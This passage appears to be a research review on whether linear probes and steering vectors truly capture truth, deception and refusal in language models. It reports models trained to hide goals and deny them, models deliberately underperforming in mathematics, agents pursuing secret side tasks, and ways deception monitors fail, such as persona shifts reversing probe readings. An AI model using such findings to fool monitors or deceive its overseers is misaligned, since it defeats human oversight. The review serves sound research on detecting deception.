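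Sadiekh and colleagues included a good control, in which they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models this changed the index by 0.322 on average, while rephrasing the pairs changed it by 0.073. The probe was therefore responding to the meaning of "not" and not just to an extra token. But the researchers included only layers with an accuracy of at least 62.5 per cent, which was about half the layers in larger models and a fifth in smaller ones. Their labels also mark harm, not truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list "socially acceptable to assert" among the properties that a supposed truth probe might detect, and a probe for that property would also pass this test.

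### Which problems carry over from the analogy test

Barred answers can't inflate a truth probe's score. Whitening doesn't explain Marks and Tegmark's transfer results either, because they corrected for the covariance of the activations only when the training and test statements came from the same dataset. When the datasets differed, they used the plain difference of means.

Marks and Tegmark centred their data and used probes without a constant term. If a researcher centres a test set on its own average and half the statements are true, the threshold automatically falls roughly in the right place. Centring this way doesn't affect the AUROC within that test set, but it can raise accuracy above what a monitor would achieve on one statement at a time, because the monitor has no balanced batch to average over.

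Transfer tests and interventions can't rule out that a direction represents some other feature that accompanies truth in every dataset. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that these can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". A better test would be to train a probe on such statements and apply it to popular misconceptions about which the model answers questions correctly.

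### Truth readings that change with the conversation

All the controlled statements above had little or no text before them, whereas a deployed monitor would have to detect truth in the middle of long exchanges. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how probes respond when related sentences precede a statement. Relevant premises generally changed the probe's output, as they should. But sentences that should have made no difference often changed it too, and the kind of error depended on the layer, the model and the data.

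Schouten and colleagues also moved the model's representation of a premise along the truth direction and checked whether this changed the reading for the statement that followed from it. This test is more demanding than changing an answer from "TRUE" to "FALSE", because the effect has to pass from one sentence to another. They conclude that these directions causally affect how the model draws inferences from its context.

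*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between a statement's truth vector with and without context in four models. The two vectors were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in middle ones. A direction fitted to isolated statements is therefore most likely to carry over to statements with context if it comes from a middle layer. Relevant context generally changed the vectors more than irrelevant context did.

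A conversation can even reverse a probe's readings. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. After that, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

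This first probe may have detected which answer the model was expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, still labeled by factual truth, and the new probe remained accurate on such prompts. They then replayed two conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and one in which it comes to describe itself as a god while explaining chakras. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic.

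The reversal is hard to dismiss as the result of a badly chosen probe. The researchers selected the layer using general questions asked within these same conversations, which favoured layers where the probe stayed reliable. The reversal appeared as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted in later layers. It changed little when the researchers replayed another model's words instead of having Gemma take part in the conversation. A text clearly framed as a science-fiction story had a much weaker effect.

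A toy model suggests one reason for such drift. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The network learned to separate true from false linearly because this helped it predict what came next. If large models learn truth in a similar way, their truth directions may partly track the kind of text the model is processing.

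The reversal has two possible explanations. One is that the conversation changed what the model treats as true. A good probe should then follow that change, and scoring a claim about chakras as factual would accurately reflect the model's mistake. This fits the condition, adopted by Levinstein and Herrmann, that anything that represents truth must also be able to misrepresent it. The other explanation is that the direction tracks what is true for the character the model is playing. The opposite-day training rules out only the simplest version of that explanation.

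Both interpretations create the same practical problem for monitoring honesty. A monitor could compare a model's answers with what the model represents as true and raise an alarm when they disagree. In these conversations, the answers and the probe's truth readings changed together, so the monitor would find no disagreement. Periodically testing the probe on general science questions wouldn't reveal the problem either, because its readings on those questions stayed correct.

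## Do deception probes detect deception or the design of the test?

A deception probe is meant to catch a model misleading someone, even when the person monitoring it doesn't know the facts. Most probes are trained on examples in which a researcher told the model to be dishonest, and they score well on tests built the same way. Many do much worse when true and false answers follow the same prompt. In late 2026, probes trained on far more varied data did much better, although part of their success may have simpler explanations.

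### From paired instructions to a lie detector

Zou and colleagues derived their honesty direction from pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned this idea into a detector, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*:

1. Take a true fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and insert it as the model's reply, once after an honest instruction and once after a dishonest one.
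2. Record the activation at each token of the reply except the last five.
3. Train logistic regression to predict which instruction came before the reply.
4. Score a new reply by averaging the probe's output over its tokens, and raise an alarm above a threshold that only 1 per cent of ordinary replies exceed.

They built another probe from short role-plays in which a character has a reason either to lie or to tell the truth. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the instruction probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The detection rate that Cooney and colleagues corrected also came from this method.

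According to Gupta and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes can detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself. They also noted that small changes, such as using a different layer, can greatly change the detection rate.

Every reply in step 1 is true, so the training data contain no lies. The label depends only on which instruction the model read, so the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) predicts it perfectly. The training data for several other probes have the same problem.

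When Natarajan and colleagues compared their 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the choice of facts explained 2.5 per cent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0 and 4.5 per cent. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, because new instructions change the intention while new facts change only the content. But new instructions also change the wording, so probes that detected only wording could produce the same figures.

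A further experiment supports their reading better. They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as evasion and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on examples of every type, worded differently from the training prompts. The matching probe beat the default probe for 12 types and ranked in the top three for eight, compared with about three expected by chance. Yet the scores of six of the probes had an average correlation of 0.85, so instructions with different names often produce nearly the same detector.

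### True and false answers under the same prompt

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes still work when a model plays a character with false beliefs. Their 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered about 100 yes-or-no questions per character, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 answers. The prompts described the character (for example, "You are a staunch flat-earther") but never specified an answer. The researchers then ran eight earlier probes on these answers, one of them in two versions.

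Most of the probes did well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But in that test, a probe that detected only the character prompts would have an AUROC of 1. To remove this cue, the researchers put both the true and the false answers after each character prompt. They computed an AUROC for each character and averaged the results, so a probe that detected only the prompt would score 0.5.

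On Llama 3.3 70B, the Goldowsky-Dill instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, close to what prompt recognition alone would give. A probe by Cooney and colleagues, which reads the activation while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe responded to the answers themselves, but usually in the wrong direction. When the researchers inserted the same answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, this probe scored 0.991, so the inserted text did not cause the low score. The probe seems to respond to whether an answer fits the prompt.

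The two earlier probes that held up best were trained on data in which the prompt doesn't reveal the label. One, trained on DolusChat, a large set of paired truthful and dishonest replies, fell from 0.906 to 0.901. The other, trained on plain true and false statements in chat format, fell from 0.899 to 0.885. But training on prompts that reveal the label doesn't always ruin a probe. The probe based on Zou and colleagues' instructions fell only to 0.824 on Llama, but to 0.201 on Gemma 3. The Goldowsky-Dill instruction probe, which has nearly the same training data, scored lower than that probe on Llama but higher on Gemma 3, at 0.613.

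### Likelihood, belief and compliance

To explain these failures, von Klinski and colleagues built three more tests, each of which reverses the relation between truth and something that normally accompanies it.

The likelihood test uses a quiz that awards points for false answers. After 16 rounds, most with false answers, the model assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one in all 100 pairs. In the original persona data, the true answer was more likely in 83 per cent of pairs. The quiz also states the correct answer to each question, so a probe could pass this test by comparing the reply with the prompt.

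In the persona-belief test, the system prompt states that a character called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The compliance test requires the answer to a sum in a certain format, such as square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", breaks the format rule, and the incorrect reply, "[11]", follows it.

| Training data of the probe (AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B) | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
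|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired instructions, Goldowsky-Dill | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Paired instructions, Zou | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive, Goldowsky-Dill | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Plain statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
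| Plain statements alone | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" (sign reversed) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe with conflicting instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compliance distorted the earlier probes' scores most. The DolusChat probe's score of 0.032 means that it almost perfectly detected whether the reply followed the formatting rule. Natarajan and colleagues found a similar error when a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The default probe flagged a truthful answer about software faults in the 737 MAX as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

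Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that such confounds partly explain the failures in the shared-persona test. Their table gives only weak support for this in the case of compliance, because the two earlier probes that did best with a shared persona were among those that compliance misled most. The model may represent following a formatting rule differently from staying in character. The results also vary by model. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confound tests but only 0.171 with a shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that other confounds remain to be found.

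### Training on answers that break the rules

The new probe in the last row is also linear. Von Klinski and colleagues trained it on plain statements, negated statements, and questions paired with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, a prompt might instruct the model to answer "No" to everything and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both "Yes" and "No" appear as replies, and the label is always factual correctness.

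A small model shows why this helps. Suppose an activation contains

τ t + κ c

where τ is 1 for a true reply and −1 for a false one, κ is 1 if the reply follows instructions and −1 if it doesn't, and t and c are directions at right angles. In ordinary training data κ equals τ, so the difference of means points along t + c. In the compliance test κ equals −τ, so true and false replies differ along t − c. As with negated statements, the probe then ranks them correctly only if t is longer than c.

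If a third of the training data has κ = −τ, the difference of means points along

⅔(t + c) + ⅓(t − c) = t + c/3

and the ranking is correct as long as c is less than √3 times as long as t. Logistic regression, which von Klinski and colleagues used, can do better still, because it can only classify the conflicting examples correctly if it gives c less weight than t.

Adding the conflicting questions to the training data of the probe for plain statements in chat format raised its compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. This perfect score mainly confirms that the training worked as designed. The rise from 0.885 to 0.975 in the shared-persona test is more informative because the training data contained no personas. In the same test, the new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3, below the DolusChat probe's 0.934, and 0.988 on the other Gemma model. Characters from fictional worlds were the hardest, and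 the score for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was only 0.693 on Gemma 3.

Von Klinski and colleagues warn that their probe might fail because of confounds nobody has identified yet. The probe also detects factual errors rather than intentions, so it would miss a model that misleads people with true statements.

### Whose beliefs make an answer a lie?

Gupta and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, with replies that are false, or repeat a lie, but aren't meant to deceive. They ran the two Goldowsky-Dill probes on sarcastic remarks, a game of "wrong answers only" and actors reciting a scripted lie, among other examples. The probes flagged 87 to 100 per cent of the replies in these three tests. They flagged fewer than 36 per cent when the model paraphrased or translated a lie for a user. Lying content alone is therefore not enough to trigger the probes, and the framing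 seems to matter too. (The paraphrases and translations also came with honest explanations, which would have lowered the average over tokens.)

In one of their tests, the model spoke as a 14th-century farmer who says that the human eye can see evil spirits. The role-play probe flagged 96 per cent of these replies and the instruction probe flagged 4 per cent. Gupta and colleagues label the replies honest because the farmer doesn't know better. Von Klinski and colleagues would label them lies, as they do with their medieval physician, because they contradict what the same model says as an assistant. Which probe passes therefore depends on whose labels are used.

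Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition for safety reasons, since a user receives the same false information whatever the cause. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes, in the same context, that it is false. By that standard, a model that has sincerely taken on a character's beliefs is not lying.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets it outside, whereas a poker player who bluffs is acting on a guess about what the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues think a model trained to give wrong answers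 to anyone called Alice is more like the dog. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to change what the other party seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes.

Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents who must decide whether to tell the president about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also described the agent's posture and gaze, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI researcher. If the model is writing fiction for a reader who knows it is fiction, it may have no deceptive intent for a probe to detect.

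A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always ended the MASK roles. They considered whether Gemini was just following the system prompt closely, but the instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. If Gemini believes it is Qwen, saying so is a mistake, not a lie.

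Even multiple-choice tests can have doubtful labels. In one, the user says that a correct answer will help to make a biological weapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so deliberately, which is an odd way to deceive someone. Cooney and colleagues had another model check a later version of this test. It disagreed with 13 per cent of the "honest" labels and 34 per cent of the "lying" ones, partly because many of the original questions seem to have a wrong or ambiguous answer key. If all those labels are the wrong way round, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only

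0.5 + (0.66 − 0.13)/2 = 0.77

### Lies nobody asked for in the prompt

A monitor mostly needs to catch deception that no prompt requested, which is rare in test data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a DolusChat detector on Llama 3.3 70B. Of the 2,928 deceptive replies in the test, the model had produced only 122 without an added instruction. If the detector separated all the instructed lies perfectly and guessed on the other 4 per cent, its overall score would still be

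1 − 0.042 × 0.5 = 0.98

The measured scores are close to this. Two versions of the detector scored 0.72 and 0.53 on the spontaneous lies, but instructed lies were nearly always easy to detect. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for spontaneous lies were 0.61 and 0.54.

Researchers can also train a model to lie without being instructed to in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested detectors on both prompted and trained deception. On prompted lies, across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four of their detectors tended to work better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs or behaviours, the balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still usually scored lies higher than honest answers. Much of the drop in balanced accuracy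 came from a threshold that no longer suited the data.

Training wasn't the only cause of the drop. One of these models secretly assumes that the user is female and denies knowing the user's gender. When the researchers produced the same behaviour with a prompt instead of training, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of only 0.68, so it did badly on this kind of denial even without training. The "Did you lie?" probe worked well on the prompted version and got worse only after training.

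A low score on models trained to deceive doesn't necessarily mean that a probe has failed, because the models may not be lying. Cooney and colleagues examined seven earlier families of such models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. Another group trained a model to treat the user as female, but it assumed a male user in 23 per cent of new situations.

High scores on trained models can also be misleading. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on incorrect ones. Linear probes distinguished the two copies' activations almost perfectly. But in a control, probes also detected fine-tuning itself with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, regardless of the training data. Zolfaghari argues that this effect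 of fine-tuning is largely separate from the difference between training on correct and incorrect answers. But the "dishonesty" direction fell to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions.

### Probes trained on about 153,000 transcripts

The strongest evidence for deception probes comes from the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes on 152,980 of them. They avoided the question of intent by targeting statements the model believes to be false. In nearly all the training examples, the conversation or a well-known fact shows whether the last reply is false.

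Hollinsworth and colleagues' data reduce the correlation between the label and several features that usually accompany it. Many transcripts contain an honest or dishonest answer, a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No", in all four combinations. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one, so neither the first answer nor the last word predicts the label by itself. They also balanced the labels and controlled for length.

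When testing a probe, they usually insert "Yes" and "No" in turn as the reply to a follow-up question and subtract one score from the other. For a linear probe, this cancels anything that shifts both activations equally, such as the general tone of the system prompt.

The probes were tested on AI agents doing an ordinary computer task. Some agents were also told to carry out a secret side task. The best probes identified the steps that followed the start of the side task with an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another. The best language models monitoring only the agent's visible actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. When the agent was the largest Qwen model and the threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of harmless steps, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

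A probe could have inferred the label from the secret instruction alone, as in the persona tests. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this by labelling an agent's steps as harmless until it began its side task. If these steps make up a share f of all harmless steps, a probe that detected only the instruction would score at most 1 − f/2, so it could match 0.987 only if f were below 3 per cent. The comparison with the text monitors is less fair because the monitors couldn't see the agent's system prompt, whereas the agent's activations can carry information from it.

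One of the best probes is a nonlinear one, a small neural network that combines many layers and tokens. When the agent was Kimi K3, this probe had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for an average of linear probes from several layers. On the other large models, all the probe types scored within 0.05 of one another, so linear probes captured most of the signal there.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that a reader can't identify from the transcript. In one experiment, they kept multiple-choice questions that a model always answered the same way and added a hint towards a different answer. They sampled replies to each hinted prompt until they had one that followed the hint and one that didn't. This is a strong control because both replies follow the same prompt. On most of the larger models, the neural-network probe and a much simpler method both told the replies apart almost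 perfectly. The simpler method compares how likely the model is to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked about its answer.

This simple method also did as well as the probe on models with hidden goals. The researchers asked seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained, plus one of their own, about goals that each model had and goals it didn't have. The neural-network probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, while comparing the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" gave a median of 0.913. The models' internal states therefore do reveal many of these lies, which earlier probes had largely missed. But in this test, the probe added little to what the researchers could learn from the probabilities of the model's answers.

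A probe might also detect that a denial was practised rather than deceptive, because the models had learned during training to deny their own goals but not goals they didn't have. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly address this with a model they trained themselves, which recommends a fictional company to business customers and denies doing so, but behaves like the original model with free users. The probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on the model's denials to business customers but flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. Familiarity with the topic can't explain that difference, but practice might, because the model had practised the denial only with business customers.

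Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model acts as a different persona with free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. They give a similar explanation for their worst result, an AUROC of 0.63 on models that deliberately do badly in mathematics. These models may not believe they have the goal when asked about it, and evidence from a separate method for interpreting activations supports this explanation. Yet Cooney and colleagues found that the models reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new mathematics questions. The probe's score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the bad behaviour, but adding the example made the denial the kind of lie the probe had been trained on.

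Such explanations make the probes hard to refute, because researchers can always call a missed lie a sincere belief. They also imply limits on what a probe can do in an audit before release. If a model schemes only as one persona, testing it while another is active may find nothing.

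## Does steering show that refusal is a single direction?

Most of the evidence for truth and deception directions comes from probes, which read activations without changing them. The evidence for a refusal direction is mainly causal, because researchers change the activations and record whether the model still refuses. This can show that a direction affects refusals, but researchers also have to try other vectors to show that the direction represents refusal, or that no other direction has the same effect.

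### What the 2024 result established

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that adding or removing one direction controlled refusals in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that the direction matters, because changing it would not have affected refusals if it only recorded the topic of a prompt and later layers ignored it.

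"A single direction" can mean either that one direction is enough to control refusal or that only one direction controls it. The experiments support the first claim, but finding one direction that works doesn't test whether others do too.

The experiments also don't settle what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for a concept such as "harm" or "danger". If a model refuses requests that seem dangerous, a vector that makes every request seem dangerous will also cause refusals. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues later found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. A model could still represent a request as harmful when it did not refuse.

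### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline many requests that aren't dangerous. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of request. Some asked for help with crimes or hate speech. Others were incomplete, had no definite answer, required abilities the model lacked or treated the model as a person. Each direction was the average activation for 32 prompts of that kind minus the average for 32 harmless ones.

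In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.55. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same kind of request had average cosines of at least 0.97. The directions formed two clusters, one for dangerous or inappropriate requests and one for incomplete or impossible requests. The mean of 0.55 is weak evidence of a shared refusal mechanism, because ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, and a shared comparison group can produce a cosine of 0.5 by itself.

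The researchers also checked whether the directions merely reflected the topics of the prompts. Each of the 11 kinds of request covered many topics, and politics and law appeared in all of them. The researchers then rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. When they turned dangerous requests into requests the model was unable to fulfil, the resulting direction raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The directions therefore depend partly on the reason for refusing, although two other rewrites of dangerous requests had no such effect.

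Joad and colleagues then steered the model along each direction. Their main finding was that all 11 gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, as if they all turned the same knob. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 98 to 100 per cent of harmful requests and 88 to 100 per cent of harmless ones. But the directions have little room to differ when a model refuses almost everything, and the table shows that they did differ at lower strengths.

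| Requests used to compute the direction | Cosine with the crime direction | Harmless requests refused, strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 1.00 | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety concerns | 0.89 | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.81 | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.80 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
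| General harmful requests | 0.73 | 59% | 99% | 100% |
| XSTest, a test for needless refusals | 0.72 | 65% | 96% | 98% |
| No definite answer | 0.57 | 40% | 71% | 90% |
| Abilities the model lacks | 0.48 | 38% | 69% | 96% |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.41 | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 38% | 47% | 88% |

The trade-off looks more uniform when directions are compared at the same over-refusal rate instead of the same strength. The crime direction at strength 30 and the "person" direction at strength 60 both made the model refuse 66 per cent of harmless requests, and 98 and 100 per cent of harmful ones respectively. But the model already refused at least 89 per cent of harmful requests at strength 10, so this measure had little room to vary. The low-strength figures also need some caution, because at strength 10 the model refused 20 to 29 per cent of harmless requests,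 although the test set was built so that the unsteered model would refuse half.

The reasons the model gave differed much more between directions. When steered along the "person" direction, Gemma always cited its own nature or limits. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced replies such as "I'm not sure what you mean", even when the question was about stealing. The pattern was weaker in the other two models. In Qwen-7B, the "person" direction mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

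How the researchers counted refusals may explain some of the uniformity. Their automatic classifier agreed with three human annotators on 96 per cent of the responses the annotators had labelled unanimously. On the disputed responses, it tended to count requests for clarification as refusals. In one example, the model was asked where to take a friend for dinner and replied by asking what food the friend liked. If asking for details and condemning a crime both count as refusals, directions with quite different effects can get the same score.

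### One control dimension or several concepts?

One explanation is that the model has a single control direction g and refuses when an activation lies far enough along it. Adding a unit vector r with strength α moves the activation α(r · g) along g. Any direction with a positive cosine with g will then cause refusals if α is large enough, and directions with smaller cosines will need a larger α.

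The table fits this explanation fairly well if g is close to the crime direction. At strength 60, the seven directions whose cosines with the crime direction were above 0.7 made the model refuse nearly everything, and among the other four, a lower cosine went with a weaker effect. But choosing the crime direction after seeing the results makes a good fit more likely. The fit is worse if g is close to the average of all 11 directions, because the XSTest direction has the lowest cosine with that average (0.57) but had one of the stronger effects.

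Perpendicular directions are also compatible with a single control dimension. A vector halfway between two perpendicular vectors has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The near-zero cosine between the XSTest and incomplete-request directions therefore doesn't show that they work through separate mechanisms.

Another explanation is that the model represents danger, missing information and inability as separate concepts whose directions share a component. The shared component would cause the refusal, and the rest of each direction would determine the stated reason. To compare the two explanations, a researcher could split each direction into the shared component and the remainder, scale both to the same length, and steer with each separately. If the remainders also caused refusals, a single control dimension would not be enough to explain refusal.

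Removing a direction gives some evidence that refusals involve separate concepts. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests remained. Ordinary refusals therefore seem to depend on more than one direction, even if adding any of the 11 directions has a similar effect.

They also looked for sparse autoencoder features shared by all 11 kinds of refusal. For each kind, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They report that, at one layer, 878 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. But their comparison of pairs shows two kinds with only 787 features in common, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Ties may also explain part of the overlap, if many features on the lists were hardly ever active.

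Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions that control refusal. They found "concept cones" with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. A cone consists of every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ of perpendicular vectors b₁ to bₖ in which no weight λᵢ is negative and at least one is positive. Many of the directions they sampled from each cone affected refusal, though the weakest ones worked less well as the number of dimensions grew.

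Adding vectors from a five-dimensional cone could affect refusal through a single control direction, g, because five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with g. The effects of removing a vector are harder to explain this way, because projecting out a vector with cosine c to g removes only c² of the activation's component along g, which is one fifth here. If removing such a vector has a large effect on refusals, the single-direction explanation is probably wrong.

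Wollschläger and colleagues also found that removing one direction can change how strongly the model's later activations point along another, even when the two are perpendicular, because later layers mix the information. They therefore looked for directions that stayed unaffected when they removed the others. They found several, each with a clearly larger effect on refusal than random vectors. However, their search used the same target responses for every direction, so these directions may be different ways to produce one behaviour rather than separate concepts the model normally uses.

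### Danger or grammar?

An independent researcher argued in a 2026 forum post that the refusal direction has more to do with a request's grammar than with its danger. The researcher took the first principal component of the differences in activations between 15 pairs of phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course". The study covered nine models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The researcher then tested the direction on 20 sets of four sentences. Each set contained a harmful request, such as "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", a harmless version, such as the same sentence about a candle, and a statement about each topic. The difference between requests and statements had an average partial η² of 0.64, compared with 0.08 for the difference between harmful and harmless content. Partial η² is the share of variance a factor explains after setting aside the other factors' contributions. The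 harmless version scored higher than the harmful one in 77 per cent of cases, the opposite of what the researcher expected from a danger direction.

This is good evidence that the direction from these 15 pairs doesn't measure danger, but weak evidence about the direction in Arditi and colleagues' work. They compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so the difference between requests and statements is less likely to be a confound. The forum post instead compared ways of starting a reply. Models without chat training, which hardly ever refuse, also ranked requests in nearly the same order, so the direction may not be specific to refusal. The post doesn't test whether steering along it changes refusals.

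To control for grammar, the researcher computed another direction from 20 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Grammar still had a partial η² of 0.61, compared with 0.006 for content. But a direction computed only from requests isn't necessarily perpendicular to the difference between requests and statements. If turning a request into a statement moves an activation three times as far as replacing "bomb" with "candle", the projection onto a random direction will typically also change three times as much. The researcher would need to report results for random directions before concluding that grammar dominates this direction in particular.

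### What a steering effect has to beat

Steering gives later layers activations they don't normally receive, which can change behaviour whatever the vector represents. Longer vectors usually cause larger changes, so researchers need to compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a story-writing model towards or away from a category of events labelled "social". At the two highest strengths, a random vector lowered the measured rate of these events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The intended vectors still changed the rate by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. But without the random comparison, a vector that lowered the rate by 7 points could have been mistaken for a weak "social" direction.

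One random vector is not enough for a significance test. If a steering vector beats all m random vectors in a comparison, the p-value is 1/(m + 1), the smallest possible. That is 0.5 for one random vector and 0.05 for 19. Random vectors are also a fairly easy baseline to beat.

Directions for unrelated concepts are a harder test because they are more likely to lie where the activations vary a lot. They can also show whether an effect is specific to the intended concept. *SteeringControl* (2025) measured side effects on other safety-related behaviours and found severe ones for some combinations of model, method and target behaviour. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) points out that studies that steer one concept at a time do not show whether that concept is independent of others.

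In the refusal experiments, the direction for incomplete requests can serve as a control for the danger directions. It has little to do with danger, but steering with it at high strength made Gemma refuse 98 per cent of harmful requests. A large rise in refusals is therefore not enough to identify a danger direction. Joad and colleagues also steered with randomly chosen autoencoder features, which had much weaker effects, so not every vector causes refusals. A direction unrelated to refusing, such as one that separates French from English, would be a stricter control at the same strength.

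### Steering towards the letter C

Even a vector that beats random controls may not represent the intended concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, using multiple-choice questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They computed steering vectors while A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors.

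Steering with a vector that represents "expected" should shift the model towards whichever letter now has that meaning, while a vector that represents the letter C should still shift it towards C. The researchers measured how much steering changed the difference in log probability between two answers, then subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length. With the original letters, the shift towards the intended answer was 4.63. Across the five other assignments, the shift towards the old letter ranged from 3.00 to 4.13, and the shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. When all three letters had changed meaning, steering moved the model slightly away from the intended answer.

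The part of each vector that most directly influenced the choice of letter made up 15 per cent of the vector's squared length but kept 96 per cent of this effect. On questions about whether everyday actions are good or bad, however, the vectors followed meaning more than letters. Gao and colleagues could not have told these cases apart if they had used only the original letters.

*Causality ≠ Invariance*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a similar dependence on format. It studied vectors that cause a model to perform a task it has seen in examples. For the same concept, vectors from open-ended questions were nearly orthogonal to vectors from multiple-choice questions, although both kinds could make the model perform the task.

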